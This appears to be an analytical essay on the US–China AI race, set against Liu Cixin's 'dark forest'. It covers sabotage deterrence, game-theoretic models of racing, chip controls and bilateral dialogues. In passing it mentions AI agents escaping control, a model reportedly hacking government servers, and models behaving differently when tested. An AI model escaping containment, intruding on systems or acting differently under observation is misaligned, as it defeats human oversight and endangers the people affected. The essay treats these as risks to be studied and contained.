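Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that rivals would spy on and threaten each other's projects even without MAIM. They argue that agreed escalation ladders, continuing talks and inspections would make a mistake less likely than in an unplanned confrontation. They also think that most forecasts leave months or years between AI taking over AI research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

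That is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the problem. It is a weaker defence of MAIM in practice, because the capacity for sabotage already exists but the inspections that would reduce errors don't. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines the assumption such a regime would have to make, that there is some level of progress outsiders can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

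Hendrycks and Khoja suggest one such level, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. But they report that most frontier AI companies are planning for such a recursion. The rule would therefore give China grounds to sabotage leading American companies for carrying out their existing plans. An American government that adopted MAIM would have to restrain its own industry or accept the risk of sabotage.

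### Would the threat deter anyone?

Sceptics have also questioned whether the threat of sabotage is enough to deter a state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation point out that a state loses much the same thing whether it gives up its AI project or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would still lose more by trying. It would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and pressing on through repeated warnings would show its rivals that it was determined to dominate them.

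Other critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can usually tell who has attacked it and can threaten to retaliate, but a state might not know who had interfered with its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this misunderstands MAIM. They say a rival would act before the project is complete, so it wouldn't need to retaliate, and the fear of sabotage can deter even if no one can identify the saboteur.

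That reply concedes that MAIM involves striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which they describe as preemption. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (November 2026) finds that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it negotiate away its programme have not succeeded so far. Iran is far weaker than China and has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A similar campaign between the United States and China would be much riskier, and Iran's example gives little reason to expect it to work.

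### When winning seems worth any risk

An article from the Lowy Institute, which also published Jersey Lee's essay, gives a different reason to doubt deterrence. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as capable as a human across most kinds of work. The article argues that if the first country to build AGI gains an enormous and permanent advantage, the stalemate of nuclear deterrence gives way to a race. Each government would release an unfinished, unsafe system to keep the other from releasing one first. "Preemption" here means deploying AI before a rival does, not attacking the rival.

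The article calls this situation the "suicide region". Both governments know that the technology might destroy everyone, but each is more afraid of losing. A company wouldn't make a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but the article says a government might, because everyone would share the disaster while the winner would keep the whole prize.

The reasoning holds only under certain beliefs, and a small calculation shows which. Score both catastrophe and defeat as 0, sole victory as 1, and a safe draw in which neither side races as 0.9. With a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 0.5. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning when catastrophe doesn't happen, so racing is worth 0.25. Holding back while the rival races is worth 0. If *u* is the chance that the rival will race, restraint is better when

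0.9 × (1 − *u*) > 0.5 × (1 − *u*) + 0.25 × *u*,

which is true as long as *u* is below about 0.62. A government would race regardless only if it valued a safe draw at less than half of victory, so that it would rather toss a coin between ruling the world and ruin. Otherwise it races because it is fairly sure that its rival will, and evidence about the rival can change that.

Like the British army memo about Persian railways, the Lowy article compares racing with defeat and leaves out the draw. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that the draw, mutual restraint on frontier AI, is the rational choice for each state. Their argument is right if both governments take the danger seriously and don't expect to win safely. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent would value racing alone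 at 0.98, more than the draw, and would need some other reason to hold back.

MAIM is meant to supply that reason. If a rival would stop half of all solo bids for dominance, the value of racing alone would fall from 0.98 to 0.49, well below the value of a draw. But the threat encourages restraint only if a state expects its rival to leave it alone when it holds back. If the rival can't tell restraint from a secret project, it may sabotage both, and the threat then gives neither side much reason to hold back.

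## Which conditions of the dark forest hold between the United States and China?

Luo Ji's hunters cannot see one another, and any of them may leap ahead in technology without warning. They compete for a fixed stock of matter and have no dealings with one another. Liu also treats each civilization as a single actor. The United States and China partly meet some of these conditions, and whether they meet a given one often depends on the area of AI.

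### Can each side see the other?

Each country can see a good deal of the other's AI. Chinese companies usually release a detailed paper with each major model, and many also publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model. Independent groups test public models from both countries on the same benchmarks. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much land and electricity.

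In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, who has worked in the technology industries of both countries, objects to comparing the two governments to suspects in separate interrogation rooms, who choose once and cannot talk. He writes, "We can see China's actions and words. They can see ours." He thinks the national security side of the rivalry may still be close to a prisoner's dilemma, but one played over many rounds, in which each side can respond to what the other has done. But he also reports that DeepSeek's innovations surprised both governments. American spies could still have missed them even with access to all the Chinese government's files, because the knowledge was held inside a company.

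AI companies hide their best work from competitors, and so from foreign governments too. When METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company gave it access to confidential evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A Chinese official reading the report would learn that Anthropic's research was accelerating, but would have to guess how.

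American companies have recently begun to reveal a closely guarded measure called pretraining loss, which scores how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of its training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures and proposed that developers use such measures to set limits on their own progress. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he admits that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thinks shared safety measures matter more.

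Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He points out that loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems. Someone who knew a rival's loss would therefore know how good its model was after the first stage, but not how much the second stage had improved it.

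Even without secrecy, the United States and China would struggle to judge each other's AI capabilities. Cai contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The Cold War rivals could estimate the number and explosive power of each other's weapons from satellites and check them under treaties. Nobody can count a large model's abilities in that way, and even its developers often can't explain how it works. She writes that people in China worry about American leads they cannot observe, for example in running models more efficiently or in assembling military data.

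The American and Chinese governments know who their rival is and can try its products, but they don't know what its companies haven't released or how its leaders would use it. A chain of suspicion can therefore form between them, even though they aren't strangers meeting by chance, as civilizations in the dark forest are.

### How sudden are the leaps?

METR tracks AI progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year. The best public models could handle tasks that take a person up to 27 hours.

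OpenAI's loss figures show an even sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines 13 models that OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The calculation excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model, so the acceleration doesn't depend on it.

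OpenAI's rapid progress may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, it benefited from two years of research and a stock of unused computing power at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up on delayed progress, and the pace may not last. But a rival would still see a company that had seemed stuck make several years' progress in a few months.

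Time horizons also need careful reading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters more for interpreting early progress than recent progress, since the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

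A government that judged its rival by benchmark charts alone could badly overestimate it, because real work is messier than a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. For the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times what OpenAI had found in practice and 41 times what Google had found.

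Luo Ji's argument depends on leaps of practically unlimited size, not just rapid progress. In AI, such leaps would have to come from AI improving AI in a feedback loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase.

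Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. Better models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he used to. But he thinks the middle stage could still fail, because experiments need computing power, which extra researchers, human or AI, can't supply. He says an "intelligence explosion", in which progress would keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, is "far from inevitable".

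In the novels, a technological explosion is frightening because it can happen in the centuries between a question and its answer. Washington and Beijing can exchange messages in seconds, much faster than AI changes, but AI can change a great deal while they negotiate a treaty. The talks that led to the 1972 treaty on missile defences lasted two and a half years. At METR's current rate, AI models' time horizons would double about eight times in that period and end up about three hundred times as long.

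### Does a three-month gap calm fear or sharpen it?

China is close behind the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day on which a public closed model scored as high on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

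The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will grow each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. It also depends on the measure. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its figure from a Mozilla report. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index at its October launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. As Raschka warns, companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and that could be true in either country.

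How much three months matter depends on the pace of progress. If the follower is *L* months behind and time horizons double every *D* months, the leader can do tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

Graylin writes that the gap between the two countries' best models was once 12 to 14 months and had shrunk to two or three by spring 2026. If time horizons used to double once a year, a 13-month gap would have let the leader's models do tasks about 2.1 times as long as its rival's could. At the present rate of doubling, a three-month gap lets them do tasks about 1.8 times as long. The gap in months has shrunk by about three-quarters, but on these figures the difference in task length has hardly changed. This is only a rough guide, because the yearly doubling is invented and the published estimates of the gap don't measure time horizons.

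A small gap should calm both sides if no advantage lasts. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and Graylin expects a lead in software to disappear within weeks or months. He cites Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking skills were treated as proof that the United States was winning until tests suggested that a public OpenAI model was about as good at hacking. If leads are this brief, a state loses less by holding back while its rival races, so in the worked example it can tolerate more doubt about its rival before it races too.

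But a small gap also leaves little time for caution. A country with a year's lead could spend three months on extra safety tests and still be well ahead. If its lead were only three months, its rival would have caught up by the time the tests were done.

Reactions so far suggest that a close rival frightens the leader. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) reported on the mood in Silicon Valley in July, when analysts said that Moonshot's earlier model could narrow the gap to "weeks". Some of the anxiety was presumably about losing customers to a cheaper product.

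Cai sees a similar fear in governments and calls it "window" anxiety. The United States restricts chips because it sees its lead shrinking, and China hurries to build computing infrastructure because it fears being shut out for good. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that believing the other side is ahead may be more dangerous than the actual ranking. The gap is small enough that either government could come to believe the other is ahead.

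A small gap in AI between the two countries therefore reassures a government that expects new abilities to spread, but alarms one that expects the winner to keep everything. Fast progress adds to the alarm because the trailing country could take the lead between one intelligence report and the next.

The United States and China can already devastate each other with nuclear weapons, and they have lived with that danger for decades. Luo Ji's hunter, by contrast, fears that a civilization too weak to threaten him now will become able to destroy him. A leap in AI would create a similar danger only if it made one side's nuclear weapons useless.

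### What is scarce?

Ye Wenjie's second axiom is that civilizations keep growing while the total amount of matter in the universe stays fixed. In AI, the closest equivalent to that matter is advanced chips, because a chip in Texas cannot also train a model in Shanghai. According to an October 2025 Federal Reserve report cited by Cai, the United States has about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has about 14 per cent.

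The US government has tried to keep it that way. According to the Cairo Review, officials expanded the controls of October 2022, first by lowering the performance at which a chip needs a licence and listing more technologies, then by blacklisting Chinese companies along the whole supply chain. In April 2025 they banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules. China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, which car makers and chip companies elsewhere need.

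The United States later allowed Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200. The Chinese government then made Chinese companies ask for permission to buy it. According to Graylin, who cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, China had not bought any by spring 2026. A civilization in the dark forest that was short of matter would hardly refuse more of it. The Chinese government presumably accepted a short-term shortage to give its companies a reason to buy Chinese chips.

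Data centres compete for scarce electricity with local homes and factories, but an American data centre takes no power from China. Graylin writes that China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. This may help China build data centres, but it doesn't stop Americans from building power stations.

Talent lies in between. A researcher can't work full time for companies in both countries, so each country can hire people away from the other. But universities can train more people, and about half the world's AI researchers come from China. Cai quotes an official American commission on AI and national security, which warned that cutting all ties with China could deprive American universities and companies of scarce talent.

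Published weights and safety tools don't run out, because one person's copy leaves everyone else's intact, but the chips needed to run models are scarce. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. It still planned to publish the model's weights the following week. Other companies could then run Kimi K3 on their own chips, so Moonshot could spread its model further than its own hardware allowed. Anyone who downloads the weights still needs chips to run them, so free weights reduce the chip shortage without ending it.

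On 16 October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

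Controls on chips ration something scarce, since the chips one country uses are unavailable to others. But if China let foreigners copy a model, it would keep the technology and could lose only its advantage over them or some control over how they use it. Such an advantage is scarce in a way that Liu's axiom leaves out, because only one country can be ahead, however many chips the world makes. Plentiful chips could ease the rivalry if the two governments care mainly about having enough, but won't end it if they care mainly about being first.

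Safety work is easier to share, but companies still have reasons to withhold some of it. Cai argues that when one country makes its models easier to inspect and control, the other has less to fear, so both gain. But Anthropic redacted METR's report because evidence about risk can also help a competitor. Companies can share a method for testing models more freely than the results of testing their best model.

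### How separate are the two countries?

Luo Ji makes an exception for Earth partly because it has a single interdependent ecosystem. Cai describes a similar interdependence in AI, under the term "symbiotic competition". She argues that competition continues, but that supply chains, shared risks and research ties limit how far it can go.

In the chip supply chain, American companies lead in chip design and design software. A Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, Japan supplies materials, and Taiwan and South Korea manufacture the best chips. China refines rare earths, tests and packages chips, and buys them in large numbers. Because no country can do everything itself, a country that tries to cut out a rival also harms itself.

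That damage has not stopped either government from using the other's dependence as a weapon, and both are trying to reduce their own. Graylin reports that Chinese chips are still one or two generations behind, but that companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu are adapting their models to run on them. Cai's first recommendation is for China to develop its own chips and models so that it depends less on others. This is sensible advice for a country under export controls, but following it would weaken the tie that she expects to restrain conflict.

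She also mentions an awkward precedent, a review in *The Economist* of Ferguson's 2008 book *The Ascent of Money*, which used the phrase "symbiotic competition" for his account of the financial ties between the United States and China. Twelve years later, Ferguson was welcoming a cold war between the two countries. The financial ties may have delayed the quarrel or made it milder, but they didn't prevent it.

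**Shared risks.** Both countries are vulnerable to deepfakes, AI-driven cyberattacks and models that escape human control. In 2023 they were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. Cai takes this as evidence that rivals will cooperate minimally even without trust. But signing required little of either country, and she accepts that each also wants a military advantage from AI.

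Qi's distinction between risks that are easy and hard to identify helps to explain why rivals cooperate on some dangers and compete over others. When a serious risk is easy to identify, he expects governments to manage it together even if they distrust each other. His example is AI in nuclear command, where Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When a serious risk is hard to identify, each side suspects that the other will gain an advantage or lose control, and they race. His examples are AI for battlefield command and the American reaction to DeepSeek's cheap and capable model in early 2025.

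If Qi is right, the dark forest describes some parts of the relationship and not others, and it could stop describing a technology once governments learn to detect that technology's dangers. But Qi chose his cases to illustrate the categories, so they don't test the theory. The two governments may have reached an agreement on nuclear command because a mistake would be so terrible, not because it would be easy to spot. An AI system that gives bad advice to a general could be as hard to detect in a nuclear crisis as in a conventional battle.

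Engineers in both countries use the same open-source software, tests and websites. Cai thinks this gives them a more realistic view of each other's abilities, and that some of this understanding reaches their governments. Shared technology also links companies in the two countries. Graylin notes that the American company Cursor presented a coding model as its own, and it later emerged that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

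These contacts resemble Liu's forest the least, and China's draft controls would leave them largely unaffected. But they also have the least influence on governments. Friendly engineers can tell their ministries what a published model does, but not what a rival company has kept secret. Cai herself notes that the United States limits Chinese scholars' involvement in sensitive projects, and that political rivalry could split open-source communities.

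The two countries are therefore far from isolated, though they are becoming more isolated in trade. That trend matters because the loss of a common ecosystem set the crews of Starship Earth against each other.

### More than two hunters

Neither the United States nor China acts as a single decision-maker. According to Graylin, Chinese AI companies spend far more effort competing with each other than working together against the United States. He gives separate commercial reasons for their publishing model weights. Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud services, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. An American official who saw these releases as one state plan would be attributing to China an intention that nobody there had formed.

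The Chinese state can still direct these companies when it thinks important national interests are at stake. For example, Graylin writes that the state recently pressed leading developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them. American companies have influence of their own. Cai writes that technology companies now exercise some powers that used to belong to governments, and cites a contract worth up to $10 billion under which Palantir supplies the US Army with AI systems.

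Other countries also make decisions that neither Washington nor Beijing controls. The Cairo Review says that the United States dragged Japan and the Netherlands into its chip controls, and that both still resist parts of them. Taiwan makes the chips that the United States and China want most. These governments can supply one side, refuse the other or press both to compromise.

More actors don't necessarily make the rivalry safer. A government may be unable to promise restraint on behalf of companies it doesn't fully control, and a company may have reasons to sustain suspicion. American AI companies often argue that regulation would let China take the lead, and Graylin points out that they have a commercial interest in lighter rules and more public money. Graylin and the Cairo Review's essayist have co-written criticism of the American approach, so their agreement is not independent evidence.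 But a nervous government can also question, persuade or buy from companies, allies and suppliers, which Luo Ji's hunters cannot do.

| Condition in Liu's forest | Between the United States and China | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are hidden | Both can study public models and see large data centres, but not unreleased models, training plans or intentions. | Partly |
| Power can leap suddenly | AI is improving very quickly, but nobody knows whether a leap could outrun all response. | Partly, and more than before |
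| Resources are fixed | Chips and researchers are scarce but their supply can grow. Weights and safety tools can be copied. Only one country can be first. | Partly |
| Civilizations are isolated | Trade, research and common dangers connect the two countries, though both are reducing their dependence. | Mostly not |
| Each civilization acts as one | Companies and other states make important choices of their own. | No |

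## Can communication break the chain of suspicion?

Luo Ji exempts Earth because people there can talk to each other before a chain of suspicion grows long. Washington and Beijing can easily exchange messages. But a state determined to race would also promise restraint, so it isn't obvious why either government should believe the other.

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take no resources to send and bind nobody. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), Baliga and Sjöström asked whether cheap talk can prevent an arms race between two states that would probably both prefer to avoid one. They first worked out what happens if the states cannot talk.

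### How a small fear spreads

In the worked example, all peaceful states were equally nervous, and a 20 per cent chance of facing a committed racer was not enough by itself to make them race. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, some peaceful states are more nervous than others, and neither state knows how nervous the other is.

Suppose each state sees a 5 per cent chance that its rival is a committed racer. Every peaceful state has a tipping point, and will race if it thinks the probability that its rival will race is at least that high. Tipping points are equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to 90 per cent.

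Peaceful states with tipping points below 5 per cent race because they fear the 5 per cent chance that their rival is a committed racer. Once those states are included, the chance that a rival will race is about 10 per cent. States with tipping points up to 10 per cent then race too, which raises the chance to about 16 per cent, then 22, then 28. After about a dozen steps it passes 90 per cent, and even the calmest state races. Starting from one in a million instead of 5 per cent would only add more steps. Schelling could not produce this step-by-step growth of fear in his simpler game.

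Baliga and Sjöström state the condition in terms of costs. Each government has its own cost of arming, *c*, and loses *d* if its rival arms and it does not. Let *F*(*c*) be the chance that the rival's cost is *c* or lower. If every government with a lower cost is going to arm, one with cost *c* can expect to lose *F*(*c*) × *d* by staying unarmed. Fear therefore spreads to everyone if

*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c*

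for every possible cost, provided that a few governments want to arm whatever happens. The two economists prove that an arms race is then certain, even if each government is almost sure to be one that would prefer mutual restraint.

The spread of fear depends on having no gap in the range of tipping points. If no peaceful state would race when the chance of facing a committed racer is below 10 per cent, a 5 per cent chance would not start the process. Reassurance therefore does the most good when it reaches the most nervous governments, because they are the first to pass the fear on.

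### What cheap talk can add

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann explained why a promise of restraint may be worthless in a game like this. Whatever A intends to do, it is better off if B holds back. In the worked example, if A restrains itself, it gets 4 when B holds back and 0 when B races. If A races, it gets 3 when B holds back and 2 when B races. A state that has already decided to race out of fear would therefore make the same promise as one that intends to keep it.

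Baliga and Sjöström show that if committed racers are rare enough, talks can have an outcome in which a race almost never happens. A committed racer will race whatever it hears, so it only wants to get its rival to hold back. A peaceful state also wants to learn what its rival will do, because it loses if it races against a rival that would have held back or holds back against one that races. Since the two kinds of state want different things from talks, they have reason to say different things, and their messages can carry some information.

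That result shows that talk can work but does not guarantee it. If each government assumes that the other's messages are empty, neither has a reason to send an honest one, and the outcome is the same as without talking. Talk also cannot help if committed racers are common. If the chance of a committed racer in the worked example were 40 per cent instead of 20, A would race even if it believed everything a peaceful B said.

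Talk can also start a race. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström add a third party who wants conflict and can speak publicly. If each side races mainly because it fears that the other will, a well-chosen public message can push both into racing. An American politician's warning that China must be stopped soon could have this effect, because officials in Beijing would hear it too.

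*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) considers reassurances that require some sacrifice to send, between groups whose members remember the past imperfectly. Private reassurance makes conflict less likely to begin and doesn't prolong conflicts that do begin. But if the message might leak, a failed reassurance becomes part of the public record and makes later ones harder to believe, so conflicts last longer. Over time the two groups tend to get stuck in either peace or conflict. On this reasoning, governments should use private channels when a reassurance may well fail, and make public pledges when they are fairly confident of keeping them.

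### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office. In Lima in November 2024, however, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

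Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the US–China AI dialogue at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), concern had grown in both countries since Anthropic released Mythos in April, but by July the governments had announced few details of the talks.

The next conversation took place in New York on Sunday, 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions it in one sentence at the end of a report on trade talks between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. China's commerce ministry called the conversation the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks had been separate and led by diplomats and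 security officials.

Discussing AI alongside trade brings it to senior officials who meet often. But it may also tempt either government to offer safety talks in exchange for lower tariffs or more chips, or to suspend the talks when a trade dispute flares up.

Xi visited Washington later that week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The next round of the dialogue was planned for November. Bessent had described the channel as an emergency hotline, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). He hoped the two sides would work out protocols for AI agents that escape control and for attacks by non-state groups.

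The two sides did not settle on a common name. Trump's administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term. But China's foreign ministry kept calling the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The November round is harder to trace. On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides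 to share methods of testing AI models. A week later the governments had not announced a separate date.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

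But Bessent's account leaves the scope of the agreement unclear. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" actions and operations. A drone choosing a single truck to hit would fall under the first wording but probably not the second. In public, Xi called more generally for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

It is unclear whether officials also held the promised round of the dialogue. Gilad Abiri wrote in a Caixin column on 24 November that it was still due that month. Neither government had said that the incident channel was working. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

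### Unofficial talks

Unofficial talks have a longer record. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held more than a dozen rounds of talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security since 2019. The participants can't commit their governments, which makes it easier for them to try out ideas. They can also keep meeting when official contacts stop, as they did in the years without government talks on AI.

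One of their projects has been a shared glossary of AI terms, and the official dialogue shows why it's useful. If the channel covers only incidents involving "super intelligence", it might leave out an ordinary chatbot's error, such as the one about the merchant ship's cargo. An American official might then see no reason to send an alert, while a Chinese official who thought the agreement covered all AI would take the silence as concealment.

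Unofficial talks also may not reach the people who would have to act in a crisis. At a Brookings panel in October, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan stressed the value of an official dialogue even if it achieves little at first. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports his view that approval from the top in China lets people below know they may engage. On 23 November, Brookings held an event on the new official dialogue and the incident channel, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

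### When an accident looks like an attack

The incident channel addresses a doubt that arises before the chain of suspicion begins, about whether the other government has done anything at all. Suppose Chinese engineers find an American AI agent inside the control system of a power grid. The US government may have sent it, or it may have escaped from a company's test. Knowing which had happened would be more useful at that moment than any general assurance about American intentions.

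An alert through the channel is more credible than ordinary talk, because an attacker who sends one warns the target. Suppose the engineers at first think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They also expect Washington to report 60 per cent of accidents in time and to send a false alert to cover 10 per cent of attacks. (These numbers are invented.) If an alert arrives, the chance that the intrusion is an accident rises from 50 to about 86 per cent.

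If no alert arrives, the chance that the incident is an attack rises to about 69 per cent. A channel that both sides expect to use makes silence look suspicious, so a government that fails to report a real accident may be worse off than if the channel did not exist. A government also cannot report an accident it doesn't know about. An OpenAI model hacked into Australian government servers in June 2026, but the news came out only in late September. If a model had entered a Chinese system instead and the US government had not known, Beijing would have heard nothing for three months.

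The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on what they must report and how quickly, but they have not published any such rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a technical event could still look like an attack. If the reporting threshold were too low, the staff might start ignoring alerts. If it were too high, or the two sides understood it differently, neither would know what the other's silence meant.

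These gaps may only reflect how new the arrangement is, and governments have reasons to keep some details, such as the names of duty officers, out of the press. Chan told the October panel that he thought some form of communication about fast-moving, cross-border incidents was feasible at the first November meeting. He proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, partly based on what is already public, instead of negotiating at once over everything each side must disclose.

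Past incidents are less encouraging. The two countries had a way to talk when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in early 2023, but the United States didn't believe China's explanation that it was a civilian airship blown off course. It called the airship a spy balloon and shot it down. The Pentagon said that Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day and that China refused. American officials later came to think that wind had pushed the balloon off its planned route, though they still maintained that it was built for spying.

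A channel for alerts might do somewhat better, because the government with something to explain makes contact and the other only needs to receive the message. The receiving government would still have to believe the explanation. A government that has its engineers share technical details quickly is more likely to be believed than one that sends only a denial.

As Abiri points out, an incident alert is useful only after something has gone wrong. He argues that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system. An agreement on those requirements would prevent some accidents.

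### Doubts about intentions

A pledge of human control addresses the first level of the chain, in which A doubts B's intentions. By itself, the pledge gives A little reason to trust B, because a government that planned to let AI run its military would have every reason to make the same pledge, and its rival cannot see how decisions are made inside a command post.

The pledge may still change how officers interpret an ambiguous event. If both governments have forbidden AI to start a major operation by itself, and an AI system appears to have started one, the officers have an extra reason to suspect a malfunction. The pledge also gives people inside each government something to cite when a contractor or a general proposes to take humans out of a decision. Neither effect requires much trust, but both weaken if officers come to think the other side doesn't mean to keep the pledge.

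Sharing test methods could do more, because it may change what each government wants. Suppose better tests convince A that hastily built AI is more dangerous than it had thought, so both of its payoffs from racing in the worked example drop by half a point. A will then restrain itself as long as it thinks the chance that B will race is no more than one in two, up from one in three. If B sees the same results, A also has reason to expect B to be more cautious. Some committed racers might be states that had thought racing was safe.

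At the October panel, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that such exchanges could improve safety without requiring either country to accept binding limits. His examples were testing whether a model might escape control, dealing with models that behave differently when they notice they are being tested, and building "sandboxes" (closed computer environments) that can contain a model. He expected the best near-term result to be something short of cooperation but better than "unbridled competition".

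These exchanges also have drawbacks. A method that reveals dangerous abilities can also help engineers measure and improve them, so each government will want to keep some tests to itself. And a country that learns how to build AI more safely might decide that it is safe to race faster. That would push A's payoffs from racing back up, although the race would carry less risk of an accident.

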